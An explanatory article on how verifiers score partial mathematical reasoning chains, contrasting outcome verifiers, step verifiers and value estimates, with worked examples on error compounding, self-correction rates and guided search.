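# Scoring unfinished chains of reasoning: outcome verifiers, step verifiers and value estimates

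## Chains of reasoning, the models that score them, and what value means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it can write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it states an answer. These steps can greatly improve accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model trained to give only the answers to grade-school word problems got 5.2% of them right, while a model of the same size that wrote out its working got 20.6%.

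Any step in a chain of reasoning can be wrong, so researchers train other models to score the reasoning. A program can use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide a solution as it is written, or to train the model that writes them. It is fairly clear what a score should measure when a solution is finished and has an answer to check, but a score for an unfinished solution could mean several different things.

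### Writing one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything it has written so far. It draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. For a problem x and a response y of n tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

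P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, represent the process as a tree. The root is the problem, each node is the text so far, and each child adds one token to its parent. The model cannot return to an earlier node and choose a different child, although an outside program can discard text and restart the model from any node. Without a restart, an error in line two remains in the text, and every later token depends on it.

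Some text generators work differently. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several passes, so a later pass can change an early token.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models that generate text token by token "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". Such models still can't erase what they have written, but they have since learned to write corrections. A line such as "Wait, that should be 48" leaves the mistake in place and corrects it in later text. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes a search of model output for words like "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". On manual inspection, 94% of the matches were genuine self-corrections or recalculations, though the new working was not necessarily right.

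A few experimental models can delete tokens they have already written. In *Reviser* (2026), all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token the model had just written, which is closer to fixing a typo than to withdrawing a bad step in an argument.

### Generator, prefix, rollout, verifier

The *generator* is the language model that writes the solution. A *prefix*, or partial solution, is the problem plus whatever the generator has written so far. A *rollout* is a continuation that the generator samples from a prefix all the way to a final answer.

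A *step* is a unit of written reasoning, usually a line or a paragraph. Researchers choose the boundaries for convenience. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its generator to put each step on its own line so that a program could find the steps easily. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines. In a long trace with frequent backtracking, a blank line may fall almost anywhere in the argument.

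A *verifier* is any separate model or program that scores a solution or a prefix. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions per training problem, marking each one right or wrong by its final answer, and training a second language model to predict the mark.

### Three questions a score might answer

An outcome verifier judges only whether the final answer is right, or is trained on labels that record only this. Researchers call a learned one an outcome reward model, or ORM. The labels are easy to produce wherever a program can check answers, but they give full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Xiao and Zhu give an example in which a nonsensical argument leads to the correct solution of 2x + 4 = 10. It halves the 10 to get 5, then, for no stated reason, subtracts 2 to get 3.

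A step verifier judges whether each step so far is correct. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines an error as a step whose conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. After the first error, it is less clear how to judge later steps, because a step may follow correctly from a false premise. The paper therefore labels the whole prefix, so once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it does too.

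A value estimate predicts how likely a prefix is to end in a right answer, so it concerns text that does not exist yet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, contrasts this with step labels, which record whether a step is correct but do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path.

The last two questions can have different answers when a solution contains an error followed by a written correction. Under the first-error rule, the prefix still counts as wrong after the correction, even though it may have an excellent chance of leading to the right answer.

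### Value

That chance is the value of the prefix:

V(prefix) = P(final answer correct | prefix, generator that continues it)

The word comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions and collects rewards. The value of a state there is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward usually shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, show in a footnote why the general definition reduces to a probability here. Set γ to 1, so that delay costs nothing. Make every intermediate reward 0. Let the final reward R be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The sum of future rewards is then just R, and

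E[R | prefix] = 1 × P(correct | prefix) + 0 × P(incorrect | prefix) = P(correct | prefix).

The equality depends on those choices. With γ below 1, a long correct solution would be worth less than a short one, and the value would no longer equal the probability of success.

A small problem shows how the quantity behaves. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells them in bags of 6 at $3 a bag; how much money comes in? (There are 48 rolls, so 8 bags, so $24.) Suppose the generator has written "4 × 12 = 48 rolls". With probability 0.8 its next step is "48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags", and from there it finishes correctly 95% of the time. With probability 0.2 it writes "48 × 3 = $144" instead, and from there it notices the mistake and recovers 10% of the time. The value of the prefix is the average over what might come next:

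V = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

Writing "8 bags" raises the value from 0.78 to 0.95, while writing "$144" instead lowers it to 0.10. The *advantage* of a step is the change in value it causes, here +0.17 or −0.68. The two advantages cancel when weighted by how often the generator takes each step (0.8 × 0.17 = 0.2 × 0.68). This is always true, because the value before a step is the average of the values after each possible step, weighted in the same way.

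Suppose we replace the generator with a better one that never writes the $144 step but otherwise behaves the same. The value of "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" rises to 0.95, although the text is the same. A prefix's value therefore depends on the generator, and a value measured with one model need not hold for another. Values can also change as a single model is trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the targets for a value function shift as the model that produces the rollouts shifts.

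Some papers define value differently. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) takes the maximum over possible next steps, where the formula above takes the average. Its value is 1 if any continuation earns the reward, which also requires valid intermediate steps, and 0 otherwise. By that definition, "48 rolls" scores 1 whether the generator goes on to reach $24 eight times in ten or once in a million. This is close to a test of whether a prefix is *viable*, meaning that a correct answer can still be reached from it. Viability is a much weaker property than a high average value, especially for a generator that can write "wait" and start over.

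Nobody can compute V exactly for a real model, since the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. The usual substitute is a *Monte Carlo estimate*, the share of sampled rollouts from the prefix that reach the correct answer. A *value model* is a network that learns to predict value from the prefix without sampling continuations.

### Choosing among finished solutions, and choosing along the way

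The simplest use of a verifier is *best-of-N*, which samples N complete solutions, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the generator writes four solutions to the baker problem. The first calculates 48 rolls, then 8 bags, then $24. The second calculates 2 bags per tray, then $6 per tray, then $24. The third adds where it should multiply, gets 16 rolls, rounds to 3 bags and answers $9. The fourth takes $3 as the price of a single roll and answers $144. If an outcome verifier scores them 0.93, 0.90, 0.04 and 0.10, best-of-4 returns the first.

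A step verifier can do the same job if its step scores are combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Xiao and Zhu also describe taking the minimum, which gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

*Majority voting* needs no verifier. It extracts the final answer from each solution and returns the most common one, here $24 with two votes out of four. It is a strong baseline, but it discards correct answers when they are rare. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of problems and the majority answer was right for 66.2%, so a perfect selector could have added 8.5 points.

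Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when a learned scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 independent samples.

Both methods wait until every solution is complete. *Guided search* scores prefixes during generation and continues only some of them. Its simplest form is *step-level beam search*, which Yu and colleagues set out as follows. Sample K candidate first steps. Score each resulting prefix and keep the best b. Extend each survivor K/b times, so that there are K candidates again. Repeat until the solutions are finished, then return the one with the highest final score. (Ordinary beam search, an older technique for generating text, ranks candidates by the probability that the generator itself gives them.)

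With K = 4 and b = 2, and with invented scores that a good value model might produce, the first two rounds of the baker problem could look like this:

| Round | Prefix so far | Newest step | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | problem only | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | 0.78 | keep |
| 1 | problem only | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 bags per tray | 0.80 | keep |
| 1 | problem only | 4 + 12 = 16 rolls | 0.05 | drop |
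| 1 | problem only | each roll costs $3 | 0.12 | drop |
| 2 | 48 rolls | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags | 0.95 | keep |
| 2 | 48 rolls | 48 × 3 = $144 | 0.10 | drop |
| 2 | 2 bags per tray | 4 × 2 = 8 bags | 0.96 | keep |
| 2 | 2 bags per tray | 2 × 3 = $6 per tray | 0.90 | drop |

In round three, the generator extends each survivor twice more. Most or all of the four finished solutions give the answer $24, and the search returns the one that scores highest.

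The generator writes twelve steps under either method. Best-of-4 uses four of them to finish the two solutions that went wrong at the start, while beam search uses those four to extend better beginnings. But beam search needs twelve scores where best-of-4 needs four, and eight of the twelve are for solutions that don't yet have a final answer. An outcome verifier that is reliable only on finished solutions is therefore enough for best-of-N but may be useless for beam search.

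Beam search also drops low-scoring candidates as soon as it has scored them. The "$6 per tray" step was correct and promising, but the search dropped it because two other candidates scored slightly higher. This did no harm here, but if the scores in round one had been wrong, the search could have dropped both good beginnings, with no way to recover them later.

### Two meanings of "process reward model"

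The term *process reward model*, or PRM, is common in papers on this subject and has two meanings. Lightman and colleagues use it for a step verifier. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also mean step correctness, but warn in a footnote that other authors use the name for models that behave like value functions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it for value in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, where they define the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far.

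A single source often conflates the two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a PRM estimates whether a step is "useful or correct". In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say a PRM might predict "correctness, plausibility, or progress". Xiao and Zhu introduce PRMs as models that score whether each step is correct, then describe training them on the share of rollouts that succeed. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) says the literature often blurs the distinction between reward models and value models.

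Confusing whether a step is correct with whether the generator can still succeed after it causes practical problems. When Zhang and colleagues built a step verifier, they at first labelled a step correct if any one of eight rollouts from it reached the right answer. But a generator can sometimes reach the right answer even after a wrong step. They later kept only solutions where a language model acting as judge agreed with the rollouts about where the error was. Cinquin and colleagues tested the resulting verifier as a guide to whether a prefix could still succeed, and it performed poorly. They suspected that its training had failed to assign credit properly to early steps. It may also have performed poorly because it was trained to find wrong steps rather than to predict success.

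It is more useful to name these models by what their labels measure than by the form of the training signal. Below, a *step verifier* is a model trained on labels for whether the steps so far are correct, and a *value model* is one trained on labels for how often continuations succeed, whatever its makers call it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* would call any model with a label for each reasoning step a process reward model (PRM), even if the labels come from rollouts. That definition is convenient for someone writing training code, but it leaves open what the score means, so "process reward model" appears below only where the sentence also makes clear which of the two it is.

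## How an early mistake affects the rest of a chain

Suppose a generator gets each step wrong with probability e, whatever came before, and never repairs a mistake. The first step is right with probability 1 − e, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and for a chain of n steps

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 2% chance of error, a 10-step chain is free of error 82% of the time, a 50-step chain 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a 200-step chain less than 2% of the time. If real generators behaved like this, the best a verifier could do would be to find the first error and discard everything after it.

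### The argument that long chains must fail

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and for many years at Meta, made this argument famous by applying it to tokens. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. He wrote the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ, and concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)." He had shown a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in March 2023, and repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

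The same formula can also support a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length at which a model with step accuracy p still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of getting every step right (s = 0.5), a chain can be about 34 steps long at 98% step accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. When step accuracy is already high, an improvement too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

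The argument that errors compound exponentially rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

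The argument also depends on what e counts, because it needs mistakes that are both frequent and permanent. LeCun's slide shows a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. A token that leaves the smaller tree is beyond repair by definition. If e counts only these fatal mistakes, it excludes a false line that is later corrected, since the chain can still end in the right answer, and the rate of fatal mistakes could be tiny. If e counts every mistake, it is much easier to measure, but the assumption that mistakes are permanent is no longer true by definition.

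Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives a more formal version of this argument, with a similar weakness. Liao proves that on a single path with no backtracking or reset, a model's "decision advantage", the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its negation, shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof assumes that each step shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect trajectories by at least a fixed factor, which Liao describes as an idealization. Exponential decay follows directly from this assumption, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the assumption holds for real models.

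### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors do not occur at a constant, independent rate, and models sometimes do worse than that assumption predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had no better than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

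Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it now contained the model's own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

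Both explanations were right. With no errors in the history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy dropped further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They argue that training rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text, and that the most likely continuation of one full of errors contains more errors.

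The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that a mistake inside a reasoning trace is harmless to the rest of it, because the wrong answers came from earlier turns and the models no longer had their earlier reasoning in their context. Removing old turns from the context also helped non-reasoning models, while a prompt to re-check earlier work gave mixed results.

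Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, offer a theory of how such errors "snowball". They distinguish the calculation a model implicitly performs at step l, written t, from the text it produces, written r. The information lost at that step is the conditional entropy H(t | r), meaning the uncertainty about the calculation that remains after reading the text. The snowball error is the sum of these losses over all earlier steps. From Fano's inequality, a standard result linking uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess, they derive

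P(error at step l) ≥ [ (snowball error before l) / (l − 1) − h ] / log(|T| − 1)

Here |T| is the number of calculations the step might represent and h is a small correction. Because the formula divides the accumulated loss by the number of earlier steps, the bound rises only if the average loss per step rises. Gan and colleagues assume that later text carries less information about the calculation behind it, and look for support in grade-school word problems. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they estimate the mutual information per token between each response and the reference answer, which measures how much information one gives about the other. This estimate falls almost exponentially as responses get longer. But the comparison is between responses of different lengths, while the theory concerns early and late steps of the same response.

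They then suppose, for convenience, that the probability of a correct step falls as λe⁻ˡ (e is the constant 2.718…, not an error rate). Once that expression drops below 1, each step is only 37% as likely to be right as the one before, so a chain should fail within a few steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could sum 2,176 dictionary entries in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Errors may well make later errors more likely, but accuracy doesn't fall that fast in every model and task.

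A slower rise in the error rate fits some tasks better. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models the error rate as growing in proportion to depth, by about 0.001 per step. On permutation puzzles, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond depth 50. A constant error rate that gave 78% at depth 10 would give 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50, so accuracy fell faster than (1 − e)ⁿ. Some of the decline may come from the difficulty of finding longer solutions, since the models had to find the moves as well as track them. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Guo and colleagues limit the claim to tasks where a single wrong state ruins the result, and expect longer reasoning to keep helping with most grade-school word problems.

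### Tokens that matter more than others

If most tokens can hardly go wrong, or do no harm when they do, n is the wrong exponent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an output into k key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or outside knowledge, and n − k others that grammar and nearby text almost determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

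According to the measurements cited, key tokens make up 5% to 10% of the total. In a 1,000-token output where each token that can fail does so independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of an error-free output is about 0.00004 if every token can fail, but 0.40 if only 90 key tokens can.

That is an enormous difference, but the decay is still exponential. Doubling the output to 2,000 tokens, 180 of them key, lowers the chance from 0.40 to 0.16. To escape exponential decay, k must grow more slowly than n or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that it does, arguing that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. The measured share of key tokens, 5% to 10%, can't support this, because if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

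### A chain that can recover

The other reply to LeCun is that models repair their mistakes. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can state a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter defended a weaker version of LeCun's worry, arguing that small departures from human text accumulate until the context resembles nothing in the training data, which gives the model few examples of how to recover. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection because it trains a model on its own outputs, including the mistakes.

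A two-state model shows how much repair can change. Call a chain *on track* if it contains no uncorrected error, and *off track* otherwise. At each step, a chain that is on track goes off with probability e = 0.02, and one that is off track returns with probability r = 0.2. If p is the share of chains on track now, the share after the next step is

p′ = 0.98p + 0.2(1 − p)

The share stops changing when p′ = p, which happens at p = r/(e + r) = 0.2/0.22 ≈ 0.91. Starting from a correct chain, the share after n steps is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.78ⁿ, where 0.78 = 1 − e − r. The share settles near 0.91 within about ten steps and stays there however long the chain becomes.

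| Steps | Never made an error | On track, r = 0.2 | On track, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

By step 200, almost every chain has made at least one error, yet with r = 0.2, nine in ten are on track. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ still gives the share of chains that never made an error, but it no longer gives the share that end in the right answer. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data on how success varies with chain length, to see which better describes real systems.

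The two-state model is optimistic because it treats every error as repairable. If one error in twenty is fatal, the share of chains that can still succeed again decays exponentially, but fatal errors occur at a rate of only 0.001 per step, so the share takes about 760 steps to halve. LeCun's formula therefore applies to errors that are never repaired, and the rarer those errors are, the longer they take to ruin a chain.

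In the model, an early mistake affects the final result less than a late one because the chain has more steps left in which to recover. With m steps left, the probability of finishing on track is exactly 0.78ᵐ higher for a chain that is on track than for one that is off track. The difference is 0.78 with one step left, 0.29 with five and 0.08 with ten.

### How often models repair their mistakes

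The effect therefore depends on the repair rate r, and measured repair rates vary greatly with where the mistake came from. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning in 43% of cases on grade-school problems and 82% on harder competition problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors in the grade-school set. But in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

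This second kind of repair makes prefixes harder to score. A verifier would find an error, no correction and a false conclusion in the trace, yet the final answer would still be right in more than half of the cases.

The models corrected their own mistakes far less often than inserted ones. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning alone, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and its final answer corrected only about one in nine of these. These figures exclude mistakes that the model had already corrected within its reasoning. Inserted errors may be easier for a model to recognise because it often would not have made them. An error that was plausible enough for the model to write may seem just as plausible when the model rereads it. Repair rates measured with inserted errors therefore probably overstate how often models correct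 their own.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also found, in a manual review of 601 traces with wrong final answers, that early errors usually persisted to the end. That sample exaggerates how often errors persist, because it excludes traces where the model repaired an early mistake and answered correctly.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly changed a correct first step and found that final accuracy dropped substantially. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers at different points in grade-school solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. An error at step two lowered accuracy by 14.64%, while one at the last of four steps lowered it by 51.69%. Both results are consistent with a moderate repair rate, at which early errors reduce accuracy and late ones reduce it more. An error in the last step may also change the answer directly,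 which would explain some of the gap.

A model's failed solutions often start well. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces they show, continuations from early cuts still reached the right answer at a high rate, but the rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The model seems to have passed a point after which it rarely recovered by itself.

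The model could recover with help. Adding "wait" or an instruction to try another way inside the model's own text hardly changed the success rate, but the same words raised it substantially when they arrived as a new message from the user. Jeon and colleagues used this finding to build a correction method that cuts a failed solution at a learned position and sends a fixed instruction from there. The method raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six benchmarks. The repair rate therefore depends on how the solution is continued as well as on the text already written, so a prefix that is nearly hopeless under one method can be promising under another.

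*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that training a model to continue from the beginnings of its own failed solutions makes it better at recovering from early mistakes.

### When long chains fail and when they succeed

If errors and repairs both matter, a chain's length alone should be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, accuracy had fallen in every model family. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy fell to about a quarter of its original level, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 50% to 45%.

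The models learned to imitate self-correction before they could do it well. The share of answers from the Qwen models containing some form of reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%, and answers became much longer. On synthetic arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from 600 to about 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Luo and colleagues found traces that repeated "wait", restated the equations and made similar mistakes again. In terms of the two-state model, these generators had added steps, each with a chance of error, without adding much repair.

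More training reversed the decline in the larger models. With 32,000 examples, Qwen2.5-14B reached 66%, well above where it began, in answers averaging 4,000 tokens. The smallest models never got back to their starting point, even with 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to 15%. Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated errors. But the fine-tuning changed the content of the reasoning as well as its length, so their experiment can't isolate length as the cause.

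The longest error-free chain in these studies came from a system that relies almost entirely on avoiding mistakes rather than repairing them later. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests of single models, success collapsed beyond five or six disks.

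Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a small model for each move. The call contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so no long history of mistakes can build up in the context. The system samples answers until one leads every rival by k votes, and discards any that are too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

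1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate per move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, so a run of a million moves has about a 99.9% chance of containing no errors. MAKER used k = 3 and made every move correctly. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't require excessive voting.

The puzzle suits this method well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, each step has a short answer that a program can compare exactly, and the most common move is nearly always the right one. Mathematical arguments rarely divide into steps like these, and if most samples share a misconception, voting will select the wrong answer. Still, the result disproves any general claim that systems built from these models must fail on long tasks.

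Most checks are less reliable than this vote. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that checks each step, retries it after a rejection and keeps the first version that passes. Let α be the share of accepted steps that are in fact wrong. To finish N steps with a failure probability of at most δ, when no later step repairs an accepted error, the system needs

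α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 90% chance of success, that means α below about 0.2% for 50 steps and 0.01% for 1,000. Extra retries make it less likely that the system gets stuck, but they don't lower α, because a bad step that passes the check stops the retries. This is (1 − e)ⁿ again, with e now standing for the errors that get past the check. (Guided search has the same weakness, and can make it worse by seeking out whatever the verifier overrates.)

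### When to abandon a prefix

Finding an error early can save a lot of work. If a 50-step solution makes an unrecoverable error at step 5, stopping there saves 45 steps. But whether stopping at an error is wise depends on what the generator would have done next.

If a chain in the two-state model has an error at step 5 of 50, a program could let the generator continue, cut the chain back to step 4 and continue from there, or start again from the problem. The table gives the expected number of correct solutions per 1,000 further steps for each option.

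| Repair rate | Continue | Cut back to step 4 | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.02 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

It is best to leave the error in place when the repair rate is high and to remove it when the rate is low, keeping the four good steps if the verifier can locate the error. A step verifier that correctly identifies the error would give the same output in all three rows.

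Its report would also be the same for an error at step 48, when recovery is much less likely. At a repair rate of 0.2, a chain that is off track after step 5 has a 91% chance of finishing on track, compared with 36% for one that is off track after step 48. A value estimate measures how likely this generator is to recover in the steps it has left, and the program needs this estimate to choose well. Finding the error remains useful even when recovery is likely, because a corrected mistake stays in the context, and self-conditioning may make the later steps less reliable than if the program had removed the mistake.

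## Outcome verifiers on unfinished solutions

The easiest labels to collect for training a model to estimate value record only whether finished solutions reached the right answer. Whether a verifier built from these labels is unreliable until the answer appears, as critics often object, depends on the kind of verifier. The term "outcome verifier" can mean a program that checks answers, a model trained to score finished solutions, or a model trained to predict the final result from every point in a solution.

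### Answer checkers

An answer checker compares a final answer with a reference or tests it against a rule. For grade-school word problems, Yu and colleagues checked for an exact match. For Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, they checked that the equation was valid and used each number once.

Checkers like these also supply the reward in much of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, describe a standard method in which the generator samples a group of solutions, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes every token of the better solutions more likely. They consider the marks trustworthy but too sparse to teach the reasoning itself, because useful and pointless steps in the same solution get the same credit.

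A checker given only "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" has no final answer to check. A programmer could make it return 0 whenever the answer is missing, but then every unfinished solution would score 0, and a guided search couldn't use the scores to choose between them. The checker can help score an unfinished solution only if the generator completes it first, which is how Monte Carlo estimates work.

### Models trained only on finished solutions

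A solution-level verifier is a neural network that reads a whole solution and outputs one score, at the last token. The training loss uses only that score. The network will also output a score for a solution cut off at line two, but its training included no target for scores on unfinished solutions.

In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for models that score how much people like a response. Such a model learns from pairs of complete responses, one preferred to the other, and the training loss depends only on the difference between their final scores. The model can therefore minimise this loss while giving any score to a partial response. For example, it could score every prefix 0 and put the entire score on the last token, which would leave a search without guidance until that token.

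The theorem establishes what training permits, but real networks may behave differently. A network uses the same weights for a prefix as for a finished text, so some of what it has learned about finished texts could carry over to prefixes. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested this on 50 prompts from a set of chat conversations by comparing an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses with its scores for the finished responses. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third.

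That is better than arbitrary, but chat is an easy case because a rude or unhelpful reply is often recognisable from its first sentence. A correct first line in a maths solution reveals much less about the final answer. The test also compared the model with itself, so a consistent mistake would count as agreement.

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) tested how well two models could distinguish math solutions that would end up right from those that would end up wrong, given only the first part of each. An ordinary reward model's accuracy varied widely with the share of the solution it had read. A model trained with the paper's method was generally more accurate on partial solutions and improved steadily as it read more.

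Even a perfect value estimate would become steadily more accurate as a solution gets longer. Early on, the outcome still depends on choices that the generator has not made, and no verifier can predict them with certainty. Low accuracy on short prefixes therefore does not by itself show that a verifier is bad. Accuracy that jumps up and down as the prefix grows is more worrying, because it suggests that the scores depend on where the text happens to stop.

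### Copying the final label to every token

A token-level verifier can score unfinished solutions. It is a network trained on finished solutions, in which every token is labelled 1 if the solution's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The network learns to predict this label at each position, using only the text up to that point.

These labels can give a correct line a 0. In the baker problem, the correct first line "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" is labeled 0 in solutions that end with the wrong answer, $144, and 1 in those that end with the right answer, $24. The network receives the same input each time and must give it a single score.

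Suppose ten sampled solutions pass through a prefix and three of them reach the right answer. If the network gives the prefix a score v, the total squared error at that point is

L(v) = 3(1 − v)² + 7v²

The derivative is 20v − 6, which is zero at v = 0.3. A score of 0.3 gives an error of 2.1, compared with 3 for a score of 0, 2.5 for 0.5 and 7 for 1. So the best score is the share of solutions starting with the prefix that turned out right.

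Yu and colleagues prove this for a whole training set. Let yᵢ be the mark of solution i, and let f be the score that the model gives a prefix. The loss adds up (f − yᵢ)² over every prefix of every solution. Now pick one prefix x and collect the terms that contain it. If k solutions pass through x and c of them are right, setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

f(x) = c / k

As the number of samples grows, c/k approaches the generator's true chance of success from x, which is the value of x. No one has to label steps or sample extra continuations, because each original solution is already a continuation of each of its prefixes.

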